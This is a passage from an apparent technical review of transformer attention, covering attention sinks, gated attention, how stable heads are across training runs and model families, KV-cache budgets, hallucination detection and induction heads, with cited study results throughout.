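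A text made of one repeated token is a good test of this account. Llama encodes only the relative positions of tokens, so every copy gets the same vector and has massive activations. Attention should then spread over all the copies. As predicted, Gu and colleagues found that no head in Llama 2 7B or Llama 3 8B still met their criterion for a sink. In GPT2-XL, which adds a different learned vector at each position, 62% of heads still met it.

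### How large the sink is

Gu and colleagues count a head as having a sink if it gives the first token more than 30% of its attention on average, in texts of 64 tokens. Sun and colleagues adopted this measure for a 7-billion-parameter model they trained themselves, using the Llama design. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, a study led by Alibaba's Qwen team, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead report the first token's average share of attention over all heads. Their model is a 15-billion-parameter test model, not a released Qwen model.

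| Model | Year of the study | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 2024 | Heads with a sink | 77.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 2024 | Heads with a sink | 92.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | Heads with a sink | 99.0% |
| Qwen team's test model | 2025 | First token's share of attention | 46.7% |
| Llama-style test model | 2026 | Heads with a sink | 46.0% |

The last two figures measure different things, so it is a coincidence that they are almost equal. The Llama-style model also had much less training than a real Llama. When Sun and colleagues increased its training text from 100 to 200 billion tokens, the share of heads with a sink rose from 46.0% to 63.3%.

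For released Qwen models, the evidence is the massive activations above and the rollout maps of Liang and colleagues, which show clear sinks in Qwen2 1.5B but don't quantify them. None of these figures covers Gemma, and the Llama results are a poor guide to it because Gemma normalises the output of each block as well as the input. Most layers in Gemma 3 27B also use a sliding window, so positions far into a long text can't attend to the first token in those layers.

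The sink depends much less on the text than the rest of a model's attention does. On random tokens, 91% of the heads in Llama 3 8B still had a sink. Instruction training also hardly changed the share of heads with a sink (98.9% in the chat model).

### One pattern, several mechanisms

*The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* calls the large vector length a critical precursor of the sink. That is a reasonable description of Llama 2 7B, but a model can have either without the other. Sun and colleagues retrained their test model with different kinds of normalisation:

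| Normalisation | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, before each block | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Before and after each block | 44.7% | 520 |
| After each block, and on queries and keys | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh, which squashes each entry separately | 61.0% | 153 |

The massive activations largely disappeared, but the sinks remained. With DynamicTanh, the model still used the first token as its sink, evidently marking it in another way. Conversely, when Sun and colleagues counted the model's errors only from the 1,024th token onwards, the share of heads with a sink fell to 13.0%, while the largest activation rose to 38,470.

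*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) studied the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on 300 short texts and found that the sink depends on the query bias, a fixed vector that GPT-2 adds to every query. Setting this vector to zero greatly weakened the sink. Llama models have no query bias, so their sinks must arise differently.

Llama and GPT-2 thus share a conspicuous attention pattern but produce it with different components. They share it because both must satisfy the same normalisation rule, so we can infer little from it about the rest of their internal mechanisms.

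### What sinks are for

Researchers have proposed several explanations for sinks beyond the sum-to-one rule. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue that sinks prevent over-mixing. Every attention layer blends information from different tokens, and in a deep model too much blending would make the tokens' vectors hard to tell apart. A head that attends to the sink adds little to this blending.

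Sun and colleagues emphasise that, in their models, heads with sinks otherwise attend mostly to nearby tokens, and the sink takes up weight that would have gone to distant ones. The experiment that counted errors only at later positions supports this. When they moved the starting point from the 1,024th to the 2,048th token, only 1.2% of heads had a sink. Sinks therefore seem to help mainly with predictions from short contexts, but the experiment also changes what the model learns in general, so it doesn't isolate one cause.

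*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) argues that a model needs a sink for tasks in which it must act only when a trigger appears. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) argues that sinks can be a by-product of training and need not serve a function, because gradient descent tends to concentrate the softmax weights on a few tokens.

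These explanations predict different outcomes when heads get another way to do nothing. If heads use sinks for this purpose, a better alternative should replace them, but if sinks result only from training a softmax, they should remain as long as the softmax does.

### A softmax that can attend to nothing

OpenAI built such an alternative into gpt-oss. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), each head has a learned bias in the denominator of its softmax. Let $z_{t,s}$ be the scaled score between the query at position $t$ and the key at position $s$, and $b_h$ the bias of head $h$. The attention weight is then

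$$A^{(h)}_{t,s} = \frac{e^{z_{t,s}}}{e^{b_h} + \sum_{j \le t} e^{z_{t,j}}}$$

where $j$ runs over the positions that the layer's mask allows. The effect is the same as adding an imaginary token with a score of $b_h$ and a value vector of zero. Whatever weight this token takes is lost, so the weights on real tokens add up to less than one.

In the "cat sat" example from the first section, the exponentiated scores at "sat" were 1, 7.39 and 2.72, which gave weights of 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. With $b_h = 2$, the denominator grows by 7.39 and the weights become 0.05, 0.40 and 0.15, a total of 0.60. If no token matches the query and all three scores are −3, an ordinary softmax still gives each token a weight of one third. The gpt-oss formula gives each token 0.007, a total of 0.02, so the head writes almost nothing.

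An ordinary softmax ignores any number added to all the scores in a row, so uniformly low scores can't turn a head off, but they can in gpt-oss, whose softmax includes an extra bias term. This is especially useful in the half of its layers that attend to only the last 128 tokens, where most positions in a long text have no access to the first token. The bias makes a sink token unnecessary for turning heads off, but gpt-oss could still have one. Finding out would require measuring how much attention weight its first token receives.

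### A gate on the output

Qiu and colleagues left the softmax unchanged and put the switch after it. Their gate multiplies the head's averaged values by numbers between 0 and 1 before the output matrix:

$$\text{output} = \bigl[(A\,H\,W_V) \odot \sigma(H W_G)\bigr]\,W_O$$

Here $H$ is the layer's normalised input, $W_G$ is a learned matrix, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The gate at each position depends on that position's own vector, so a head's gate can be open at a verb and nearly closed at the next word, whatever the head's attention pattern.

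The study compared several gates in versions of the 15-billion-parameter model. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better.

| Gate | First token's share of attention | Maximum activation, averaged over layers | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.03 |
| Separate for every entry of every head's output | 4.8% | 94 | 5.76 |
| One number per head | 7.3% | 98 | 5.79 |
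| The same for all heads | 30.1% | 286 | 5.80 |
| On the value vectors instead of the output | 29.7% | 125 | 5.82 |
| Independent of the text | 36.4% | 471 | 5.92 |
| Unable to go below 0.5 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.90 |

The sink nearly disappears only when each head has its own gate, the gate responds to the current position, and it can close. The gate in the last row has the same form as the one that works, but it can at most halve a head's output, so the head still needs another way to turn off. A gate on the value vectors depends on the token being read, not the position reading it, so it can't close a head at one position only. Qiu and colleagues correctly say that sinks persist with this gate, but the sink shrinks by more than a third.

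Sun and colleagues got nearly the same result in their Llama-style model. Gates that responded to the current vector reduced the share of heads with a sink from 46.0% to 4.5%, or to 6.4% when the gate was a single number per head. Gates with fixed values left the share above 41%. In both studies, the gates that reduced sinks left prediction error about the same or lower.

These results favour the off-switch explanation. The gated models still contain a softmax trained by gradient descent, so if training dynamics alone caused sinks, these models should have them too. A proof that plain softmax attention needs a sink for some tasks is consistent with this, because the gate provides another off-switch.

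The gates in the best version have an average value of 0.116, so they remove most of what the heads would otherwise write. The heads still do nothing much of the time, but this now happens through the gates, so comparing models' attention patterns would no longer reveal it.

### Which released models use these designs

| Design | Released models |
|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax without a gate | Llama 3 (2024), Qwen3 4B and 8B (April 2025), Gemma 3 (March 2025), Gemma 4 (April 2026) |
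| Learned term in the denominator | gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b (August 2025) |
| Gated attention | Qwen3-Next (September 2025), Qwen3.6 27B (April 2026), Qwen3.8 27B (August 2026), Muse Glimmer (August 2026), Muse Spark Open (October 2026) |

Alibaba and Meta have therefore moved to gated attention. If the released models behave like the test models, the strong sinks of Llama 3 and Qwen3 will be weak or absent in their successors. This change within a family would be much larger than the usual differences between families of the same generation, but it wouldn't mean that the newer heads serve different functions.

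### Comparing models with and without sinks

A sink that two heads share inflates their cosine similarity, while a sink in only one of them makes it misleadingly low. Suppose a Llama head gives four tokens weights of 0.90, 0.08, 0.01 and 0.01, while a gpt-oss head gives them 0.01, 0.08, 0.01 and 0.01 and assigns the remaining 0.89 to its learned bias. The heads give the last three tokens the same weights, and both produce small outputs if the first token's value vector has a small norm. Yet their cosine similarity is only 0.21, compared with 1 when the first token is excluded.

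Leaving out the first token solves this problem, but rescaling the remaining weights can create another. Three weights of 0.007 each become 1/3, so a nearly inactive head looks like one with broad attention. The outlier rule of Liang and colleagues, which deletes unusually large weights before rescaling, is also riskier for models without sinks, because the largest weight in a row is more likely to reflect a real link between words in those models.

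Gated models need a different correction. Each row of their attention pattern still adds up to one when the gate is closed, so the pattern can show detailed attention to many words even though the head passes on no information from them. Multiplying the value vectors by the gate before measuring their length would fix this. Marginal attention, as Maiorca and colleagues define it, doesn't include the gate, so it would overstate the contribution of closed heads.

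The 0.76 agreement between pairs of models in the census probably doesn't depend much on sinks. The comparison uses ranks and removes the effect of position, and excluding punctuation, which can also act as a sink, didn't lower the agreement. But all the models in the census are older than the first gated Qwen release, so the census can't show whether gated models still favour the same tokens as Llama 3.

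## How stable individual heads are across training runs and families

A per-token profile adds up the attention of all heads, so two models can have the same profile even if none of their heads match. Comparing individual heads is harder, and a natural place to start is with training runs that share their architecture, data and tokenizer and differ only in random seed. If heads don't match across these runs, there is little reason to expect them to match between Llama and Gemma.

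### Small models trained from different seeds

Bali and colleagues trained about 1,200 small GPT-style models in 26 configurations. Of these configurations, 24 differ in the number of layers (2, 4 or 8), heads per layer (8 or 16), the optimizer, and whether the model has feed-forward blocks. They trained each of these 50 times. The other two are versions of GPT-2 small (12 layers, 12 heads per layer and 124 million parameters), which they trained five times each.

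A head's stability is its cosine similarity to the best-matching head in the same layer of another training run, averaged over all the other runs. In an 8-layer model with 8 heads per layer, average stability falls from close to 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5, then rises again towards the last layer. In the other 8-layer and 12-layer models, the least stable layer is between 40% and 80% of the way up. The gap between the most and least stable layers is wider in deeper models. It is also slightly wider with 8 heads per layer than with 16, though having 16 heads raises the stability score by itself because each head has more candidates for its best match.

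A score of 0.70 can mean rather little. Suppose two heads put 60% of every row on the first token and the other 40% on a single word, but never the same word. Their cosine similarity is

$$\frac{0.6^2}{0.6^2 + 0.4^2} = 0.69$$

although they share nothing except a moderate attention sink. A score near 1.0 in the first layer is ambiguous too, because early heads also closely resemble their own neighbours. If early heads typically resembled each other at 0.95 and middle heads at 0.40, a middle head that scored 0.70 would stand out more from its background than an early head that scored 0.99. The dip in the middle therefore partly reflects how distinctive the middle heads are.

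Heads could also look unstable because they move to another layer. Bali and colleagues checked this by searching every layer for each head's best match. The match is usually in the same layer, but in the middle of the model it is more often one or two layers away. The dip remains even with these matches, so movement between neighbouring layers explains little of it.

The models are tiny, and for the main results the researchers used 100 short prompts of roughly 15 to 80 tokens. Stability falls as prompts get longer, so the layer's 0.70 depends on prompt length.

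### Why weight decay makes heads look more alike

The optimizer, the rule that turns errors into weight updates, has a large effect on stability. Half of the configurations used Adam and half used AdamW, which also shrinks every weight a little at each step (weight decay). AdamW clearly raised stability in the 8-layer and 12-layer models and in all models without feed-forward blocks, but it made little difference in 2-layer and 4-layer models with feed-forward blocks. Prediction error hardly changed.

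Bali and colleagues tried AdamW because layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable. The correlation was −0.51 and −0.82 in the two versions of GPT-2 small, and ranged from −0.03 to −0.84 in the 8-layer models. They also report correlations of 1 or −1 for the 2-layer models, but these are uninformative because any two points lie on a straight line.

They conclude that controlling the size of weights makes heads more reproducible. A less interesting explanation is that smaller query weights blur the attention patterns. Take two heads that score four tokens at (3, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 3, 0, 0). After the softmax, each puts 87% of its attention on its top-scoring token, and the cosine similarity between the two patterns is 0.10. If weight decay shrinks the scores to (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0), each head still scores a different token highest, but the similarity rises to 0.72. With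 zero query weights, every head would spread its attention evenly and stability would be perfect.

Both explanations may be partly right. One could test them by checking whether AdamW also makes heads more similar to the other heads in their own layer, which blurring would do but better reproducibility of distinct heads would not. Either way, the AdamW results are the better guide to Llama or Qwen, because developers of large models generally train with some form of weight decay.

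### Whether unstable heads matter to the model

Instability matters less in heads the model doesn't need, so Bali and colleagues set the output of one head at a time to zero and measured how much the model's perplexity rose. Within each layer, they then correlated this rise with the heads' stability. A negative correlation means that less stable heads tend to be more important.

The correlations were small and noisy, and tended to become negative in later layers. The researchers summarise this by saying that unstable heads in deeper layers become more functionally important than their peers. The data are too limited to support such a firm statement. Each correlation covers only 8, 12 or 16 heads, and for unrelated quantities its standard deviation would be 0.38, 0.30 or 0.26 respectively. A trend over many layers and configurations is better evidence than any single value, but the correlations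 here are weak and were measured in only one run of each configuration.

The result gives some reason not to dismiss unstable heads as unused leftovers of training. If only unimportant heads varied between runs, the correlations should be clearly positive, and they aren't.

### Is the residual stream more stable?

Runs with different heads still make similar predictions. Bali and colleagues suggest this is because the residual stream, to which all heads add their output, differs less between runs than the heads do. They measured higher values for the residual stream than for the heads throughout, but they used a different measure for each.

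For heads they used the cosine similarity of attention patterns. For the residual stream they used centred kernel alignment, or CKA, which starts by building a table $K$ of how similar a model's internal vectors are for every pair of inputs. It then centres the tables of the two models, so that their rows and columns average zero, and compares them:

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(\bar K \bar K')}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(\bar K \bar K)\,\operatorname{tr}(\bar K' \bar K')}}$$

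CKA suits the residual stream because it compares how similar a model's vectors are across inputs, and rotating all the vectors together doesn't change those similarities. But it is less strict than the head stability score. Two runs get a high CKA if they treat the same inputs as similar, even if different components produce that similarity, whereas a high stability score requires a single head with a matching attention pattern.

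CKA can also be high for unrelated vectors when there are few inputs and many dimensions. With the simplest kernel, two sets of independent random vectors score about $p/(p+n)$, where $p$ is the number of dimensions and $n$ the number of inputs. The smaller models have 512 dimensions, so if each of the 100 prompts supplied one vector, random vectors would score about 0.84. Bali and colleagues used another kernel, and real vectors aren't random, so 0.84 isn't the right baseline for their figures. But a high CKA still has to be compared with its own baseline before it can be compared with a cosine similarity of 0.70.

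Their conclusion may well be correct, since the residual stream starts from the same tokens in every run and has to support nearly the same predictions at the end. Applying CKA to the heads' outputs as well would be a fairer test.

### How much heads write in different families

Maiorca and colleagues compare heads between families using the per-head profile, which is each head's share of everything the heads write, grouped into ten bins by depth. They computed it on 170 documents for all 67 models in the census.

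The table shows the average Spearman correlations. The first measure is approximate, so the second, the length of each head's output vector, serves as a check on it.

| Comparison | Models or pairs | Share written | Output length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, two halves of the documents | 67 | 0.992 | 0.992 |
| A model and one derived from it | 17 | 0.990 | 0.987 |
| Same architecture, different family | 108 | 0.820 | 0.841 |
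| Same family, different size or version | 55 | 0.783 | 0.884 |
| Different architecture | 2,031 | 0.373 | 0.436 |
| Heads shuffled within each model | 2,211 | 0.000 | 0.001 |

Within a model, the profile hardly depends on the text, even without the bins. A ranking of all the model's heads by how much they write on a single document correlates at 0.953 with the average over the other 169 documents, or at 0.934 with output length. For example, a head that writes a lot when Qwen processes a philosophy paper also writes a lot when it processes a chat log.

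Agreement between models here is 0.45 higher when they share an architecture, compared with only 0.033 higher for the per-token profile. Part of the reason is probably how each architecture controls the size of vectors. In a model that normalises only the input of each block, the residual stream can grow with depth, so late layers have to write longer vectors to have any effect. A model that also normalises the output of each block will distribute its writing differently across layers.

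Models from different families with the same architecture agree more (0.820) than models from the same family (0.783). The order reverses when the measure is output length, so this difference depends on the measure.

Maiorca and colleagues call the per-head profile a private signature of each model. This is well supported within models, but their comparison between models is hardly about heads. When they replaced the per-head figures with one exact total per layer, all the averages for pairs of unshuffled models stayed the same to three decimals, as expected, because each bin combines all the heads at a certain depth. The 0.373 therefore describes how models distribute their writing over early, middle and late layers. Even two models with many matching heads would agree poorly if those heads were at different depths.

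### A practical test: memory budgets for heads

If a head's importance is a fixed property of the model, one measurement of it should work for any text. Maiorca and colleagues tested this on the key-value cache, which stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens so that the model doesn't have to recompute them as it generates text. The cache takes a lot of memory in long texts, so eviction methods delete some of its entries. These methods have to decide how many entries each head keeps, and which ones.

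The researchers set the number for each head in advance:

1. They give the model a document and have it repeat the document. For each stored entry, they record the largest attention weight it receives during the repetition, scaled by the length of what the head writes from it.
2. They keep the highest-scoring entries across all heads, for example the top eighth, and count what fraction of each head's entries survives.
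3. They average each head's share $p_h$ of the survivors over 200 documents of ordinary training text.

With $H$ heads and a fraction $B$ of the cache to keep, head $h$ then keeps the fraction

$$\beta_h = H\,B\,p_h$$

of its entries, within limits of 1% and 100%. Here "head" means a set of keys and values, which several query heads may share. At eightfold compression, a head with an average share keeps 12.5% of its entries and one with twice that share keeps 25%. The shares are very stable, with a typical correlation of 0.98 between one document and the other 199 in all five models they tested.

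They then compressed the cache on RULER, a benchmark of 13 long-text tasks, with texts of 4,096 tokens. The table gives scores out of 100 for two of the five models:

| Method | Qwen3 8B, 8× | Qwen3 8B, 16× | Llama 3.1 8B, 8× | Llama 3.1 8B, 16× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget split anew for each document | 72.8 | 46.5 | 45.3 | 15.2 |
| Fixed budget per head | 91.8 | 73.3 | 92.3 | 66.3 |
| Fixed budget, with a small Qwen as guide | 91.6 | 71.3 | 93.5 | 72.3 |
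| KVzip, a second full pass over each document | 92.3 | 59.4 | 92.8 | 74.2 |

Without compression, Qwen scores 95.4 and Llama 95.7. The first two methods choose entries in the same way and differ only in the budget, so the improvement between them comes entirely from the fixed budget. At eightfold compression, the method with the fixed budget comes close to KVzip, although KVzip uses an extra model pass to examine each document separately.

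A control experiment on Qwen3 8B shows that a stable profile isn't necessarily a useful one. Attention measured while the model only read the documents, rather than repeated them, also gave a profile that was very stable across documents. But at eightfold compression, budgets based on reading scored only 53.0, compared with 91.9 for the same kind of budget based on repetition. The two rankings of heads were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.15. A head can therefore reliably receive a large share under one measure and still contribute little to retrieving text later.

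#### A small model as guide

The fixed budget sets only how many entries a head keeps. To help choose which ones, Maiorca and colleagues also ran Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on each document. They took two attention profiles from each of its heads, one as it processed the document and one as it repeated it, and fitted a linear map from these profiles to the importance of each entry in each head of the larger model. They used 48 documents per model to fit the map.

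The guide raised the score in 13 of 15 cases (five models at three levels of compression). Both exceptions were on Qwen3 8B, which is from the same family as the guide. At sixteenfold compression, the score rose by 6.0 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 6.3 for Mistral 7B and 5.4 for Microsoft's phi-4, so the guide evidently did not need to be from the same family as the model.

This is one of the more direct links between heads in different families, because the map uses a weighted mixture of Qwen heads to predict what a Llama head needs. However, it does not require any Qwen head to be the counterpart of any Llama head. Much of the benefit could also come from general information about which tokens are important, which models share anyway. Isolating the contribution of single heads would require comparing this guide with one that gives every head the same profile.

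### The same position holds different heads

Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B both have 32 layers of 32 heads, so every head in one has a partner with the same layer and head number in the other. In *LEMON*, Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026) used this pair to test whether such partners behave alike. For each head they computed the lookback ratio, which measures how much the head attends to the supplied source text as opposed to the text the model has generated. An earlier method had used this ratio to detect hallucinations, statements that the source doesn't support.

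On a single hallucinated word, the ratios of the 1,024 pairs had a correlation of 0.04. The ratio of head 13 in layer 30 was near its maximum in Llama and close to zero in Mistral. The researchers report the same mismatch across all hallucinated words in their data.

Head numbers within a layer are arbitrary, so a mismatch there is expected. Layers, however, have a fixed order. If both models had attended back to the source mainly in their late layers, for example, the correlation would have been positive even with the heads within each layer in random order. A correlation of 0.04 suggests that the feature's distribution across layers isn't very similar in the two models either.

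#### A detector that ignores head order

Bar-Shalom and colleagues then built a hallucination detector that doesn't use head numbers. In simplified form, it computes

$$\text{score} = r\Bigl(\sum_{\ell,h} g(x_{\ell,h})\Bigr)$$

where $x_{\ell,h}$ is the attention of head $h$ in layer $\ell$, $g$ is one learned function that it applies to every head, and $r$ turns the sum into a score. Swapping heads changes the order of the terms but not their sum. The full detector passes information between tokens and also receives the probability that the model gave to each token it generated.

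The researchers trained the hallucination detector on five models and tested it on a sixth, repeating this until each of the six models, from the Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families, had been the test case. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen hallucinated token higher than a randomly chosen correct one, which is 50% for guessing.

| Detector | Average AUC on an unseen model |
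|---|---|
| Lookback ratios, heads identified by number | 51.5% |
| Lookback ratios, after matching heads between models | 57.1% |
| Full detector, but sensitive to head order | 58.7% |
| Token probabilities without the attention data | 64.5% |
| Attention without token probabilities | 65.6% |
| Full detector, same function for every head | 69.4% |

A detector that ignores the order of heads scores 10.7 points higher than the version that is sensitive to it. It can learn what a suspicious head looks like and search for one in any model, rather than learning to watch a particular head, such as head 13 of layer 30, which is no use in another model.

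The attention data contribute less than the headline figure suggests, since token probabilities alone reach 64.5% with the same kind of network. But attention without probabilities does about as well, so attention contains a modest signal that carries over. At 65.6%, the detector still ranks a correct token above a hallucinated one about a third of the time. Bar-Shalom and colleagues also used Qwen2.5-32B to label the hallucinations of three of the six models, which makes the true labels somewhat uncertain.

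The detector still worked on other models and datasets, averaging an AUC of 67.7% over ten combinations that included Pythia, phi-4-mini and SmolLM2. Each test used at most 100 examples.

None of this proves that the models contain matching heads. A sum over heads can also reflect a general shift, such as many heads attending slightly less to the source. That would only require the models to respond to the same situation in a similar way on average, which is a much weaker condition than having the same heads.

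### Attention as a mark of descent

If heads are largely specific to a model, they should reveal where the model came from. *AttnDiff* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses attention to test whether someone has built a model on another developer's weights. It gives both models 60 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair differ by one word, such as one saying that parallel lines "never" intersect and one saying that they "always" do.

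For each head they subtract the attention pattern of one prompt from that of the other. They summarise the difference by its three largest singular values, which describe how big the change is and how far it follows a few simple patterns, but not which words it involves. The similarity of prompt pairs $i$ and $j$ within a model is then

$$K_{ij} = \sum_{\ell,h} s^{(i)}_{\ell,h} \cdot s^{(j)}_{\ell,h}$$

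where $s^{(i)}_{\ell,h}$ holds the three values of one head for pair $i$. Finally they compare the tables of two models by CKA. The table has 60 rows and columns however many heads a model has, and because it is a sum over heads, their order doesn't matter here either.

Descendants of Llama 2 7B were very close to the original:

| Model built on Llama 2 7B | Further training (tokens) | Similarity to Llama 2 7B |
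|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Finance | 5 million | 0.999 |
| WizardMath | 1.8 billion | 0.999 |
| Chinese-LLaMA-2 | 13 billion | 0.996 |
| Code Llama | 500 billion | 0.989 |
| Llemma | 700 billion | 0.986 |

Zhang and colleagues report similarities above 0.98 for related models and below 0.22 for unrelated families. Both results came from the same procedure, so CKA's tendency to be high for unrelated data can't explain the high values.

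Training on hundreds of billions of tokens of code and mathematics thus left most of this signature intact. The census also suggests little change, with a per-head correlation of 0.990 between models and those derived from them. The division of work among a model's heads seems to form during its original training and mostly persist through later training.

FuseLLM-7B combines Llama 2, OpenLLaMA and MosaicML's MPT through their output probabilities rather than by averaging their weights. Its similarity to MPT was 0.785, far above the level for unrelated families, even though a comparison of the weights gave 0. Perhaps learning to imitate a model's predictions also makes attention respond in a similar way. Or Llama 2 and MPT may already have been fairly similar. Deciding between these explanations would require a direct comparison of Llama 2 and MPT.

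The signature separates families sharply, yet the census found that unrelated models agree at 0.76 on which tokens receive attention. These results are compatible because the two studies measure different things. Subtracting one prompt's attention pattern from the other's removes much of the attention the prompts share. Taking singular values then discards the positions of the words, which the census's per-token profile compares. Models can therefore agree on which words receive attention and still differ in how strongly their heads react when one word changes.

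### How heads can be private while their patterns recur

A simple model reconciles these findings. Suppose that two language models each have 1,000 heads, of which 600 mostly attend to the first token, 250 to recent tokens and 150 to words related in meaning. Each model has them in a random order. The heads at a given position will be of the same kind in 44.5% of cases, which is exactly what chance predicts:

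$$0.6^2 + 0.25^2 + 0.15^2 = 0.445$$

The correlation between positions is zero, as it is for the lookback ratios of Llama 2 and Mistral. But a detector that sums over all heads gets the same input from both models, and every head in one model has many heads of the same kind in the other.

Heads in real models are even more specific to each model than this picture suggests. Different runs may have more or fewer heads of a kind, so the quality of the best match can vary from head to head. Heads with similar patterns can write different amounts, and the per-head profile differs greatly between architectures. Some heads may also do jobs that another model divides among several, so a mixture of heads will match them better than any single one. The small Qwen guide covers such mixtures.

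*AP-MAE* (2026) applies a masked autoencoder, a network that learns to fill in the hidden parts of an image, to attention patterns. The network can reconstruct patterns from StarCoder2 code-generation models it wasn't trained on, which supports the idea that patterns recur across models. However, the StarCoder2 models belong to a single family, so the result doesn't show that a network trained on Llama could reconstruct Gemma's patterns.

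This fits weak universality better than strong universality. Separately trained models seem to draw on a common set of attention patterns, but they differ in where these patterns occur and how much they use them. How much we can learn about mechanisms from this depends on how specific the categories of pattern are. "Attends mostly to recent tokens" is so broad that heads with unrelated functions would qualify, and the whole-model comparisons above can't distinguish such a broad category from a precisely defined type of head.

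## Previous-token, induction and retrieval heads across families

A few types of attention head have much narrower definitions than "attends mostly to recent tokens", which describes too many heads to identify a mechanism. Researchers have found some of these types in nearly every transformer family they have examined. These narrowly defined heads are the best evidence that separately trained models compute in similar ways.

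The best-known type is the induction head, which continues a repeated sequence. Elhage and colleagues discovered it in two-layer models. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues then tracked its formation in 34 models, the largest with about 13 billion parameters (*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, 2022).

### How the induction circuit works

Take the text "Ada Byron met Ada". If the earlier sequence repeats, the next word is "Byron". Two heads in different layers produce this prediction:

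1. In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it. At "Byron" it reads "Ada" and adds a mark to the residual stream that amounts to "preceded by Ada".
2. In a later layer, the induction head's query at the second "Ada" matches keys that carry this mark. The head therefore attends to "Byron" and copies it, which raises the logit of "Byron" as the next token.

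Let $x_j$ be the vector of the token at position $j$, and $P = W_V W_O$ the output-value matrix of the previous-token head. If that head puts all its weight on the previous position, the residual stream at $j$ becomes $x_j + x_{j-1}P$. Leaving out normalisation and scaling, the induction head's score between positions $i$ and $j$ is

$$x_i W_Q W_K^{\top}(x_j + x_{j-1}P)^{\top} = x_i W_Q W_K^{\top} x_j^{\top} + x_i W_Q W_K^{\top} P^{\top} x_{j-1}^{\top}$$

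The last term compares the current token with the token before position $j$. In an induction head, this term is large when the two tokens match. The rule works for any pair of tokens, so the circuit can continue a random sequence that never occurred in training.

An ordinary one-layer transformer can't do this, because its keys contain nothing about the preceding token. Olsson and colleagues tested this explanation by letting each head blend the key at every position with the key at the previous position. One-layer models, which normally hardly learn to use earlier text, then learned to use it much better, and deeper models learned to do so sooner than usual.

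Induction heads can also produce the same pattern in a second way. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence that some induction heads in GPT-2 rely on an earlier head that attends from the second "Ada" to the first and copies its position. The induction head then shifts this position by one and attends to "Byron". This is possible because GPT-2 adds position information to the residual stream. Llama, Qwen and Gemma instead encode position by rotating their queries and keys, so they can't use this method in the same form. Two induction heads can therefore have identical attention patterns but depend on different earlier steps.

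### Detecting the heads

The previous-token score is the average attention to the position just before the current one:

$$\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T} A_{t,t-1}$$

For induction heads, researchers give the model $N$ random tokens followed by the same $N$ tokens again. Randomness matters because only the repetition can then help with prediction. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, average the attention that each repeated token pays to the token just after its first occurrence:

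$$I = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{t=1}^{N-1} A_{N+t,\,t+1}$$

With $N = 4$, the fifth token repeats the first, so an induction head should attend from position 5 to position 2. A perfect head scores 1. On a text of 2,000 tokens, a head with evenly spread attention scores about 0.0007.

This score measures only where a head attends. Olsson and colleagues also require that the head's output raise the logit of the token it attends to. One head in their 40-layer model scored 0.85 for matching but 0.20 for copying, while another scored 0.75 for matching and 0.89 for copying. The first head also attended to corresponding words across English, French and German sentences. The researchers guess that later layers process its output further.

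Many later surveys identify induction heads by attention score alone. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) calls heads found this way "behavioural" induction heads and notes that confirming a true one requires examining its mechanism. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) looked for the training examples that promote induction heads, and its method worked worse when it considered only the attention pattern and ignored what the head writes.

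### Where induction heads occur

Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form abruptly in every model with more than one layer, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. At the same time, the models' advantage in predicting the 500th token of a text over the 50th rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats, a unit of prediction error.

The table gives the positions of high-scoring heads in some open models. The GPT-2 rows come from *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), the Gemma row from *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026), and the Qwen row from *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026).

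| Model | Layers | Layers with strong induction heads, counting from 0 | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 5, 6, 7 | 0.50–0.67 |
| GPT-2 medium | 24 | 7, 9, 11, 12, 18 | 0.33–0.79 |
| GPT-2 large | 36 | 16, 17, 19, 22 | 0.47–0.64 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 26 | 4, 15, 17, 22 | 0.19–0.88 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28 | about 14 to 20 | 0.54–0.75 |

These heads are usually in the middle of the model, but not always. The strongest head in Gemma, with a score of 0.94, is at a relative depth of 0.62, but another is in the fifth layer. *Architecture, Not Scale* also reports that high scores are scattered over all layers in Pythia and concentrated in a few bands in Qwen2.5. The two families differ in how heads share keys and values, but also in training data and much else.

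Latent attention, which compresses a layer's keys and values into one small vector, may also affect where previous-token and induction heads appear. In one such model with 192 heads, *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) reports previous-token heads in layers 1 to 5 and all five induction heads in layer 12. The researchers suggest that the shared vector pushes induction heads into the same layer, but one model isn't enough to establish this.

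*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) found induction heads in newer families too: Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 0.6B and SmolLM3 3B. In all four models, the induction heads' success on a task with several hidden contexts depended on other heads that recognised the current context. Removing those heads impaired the induction heads, so the models share a dependency between head types as well as an attention pattern.

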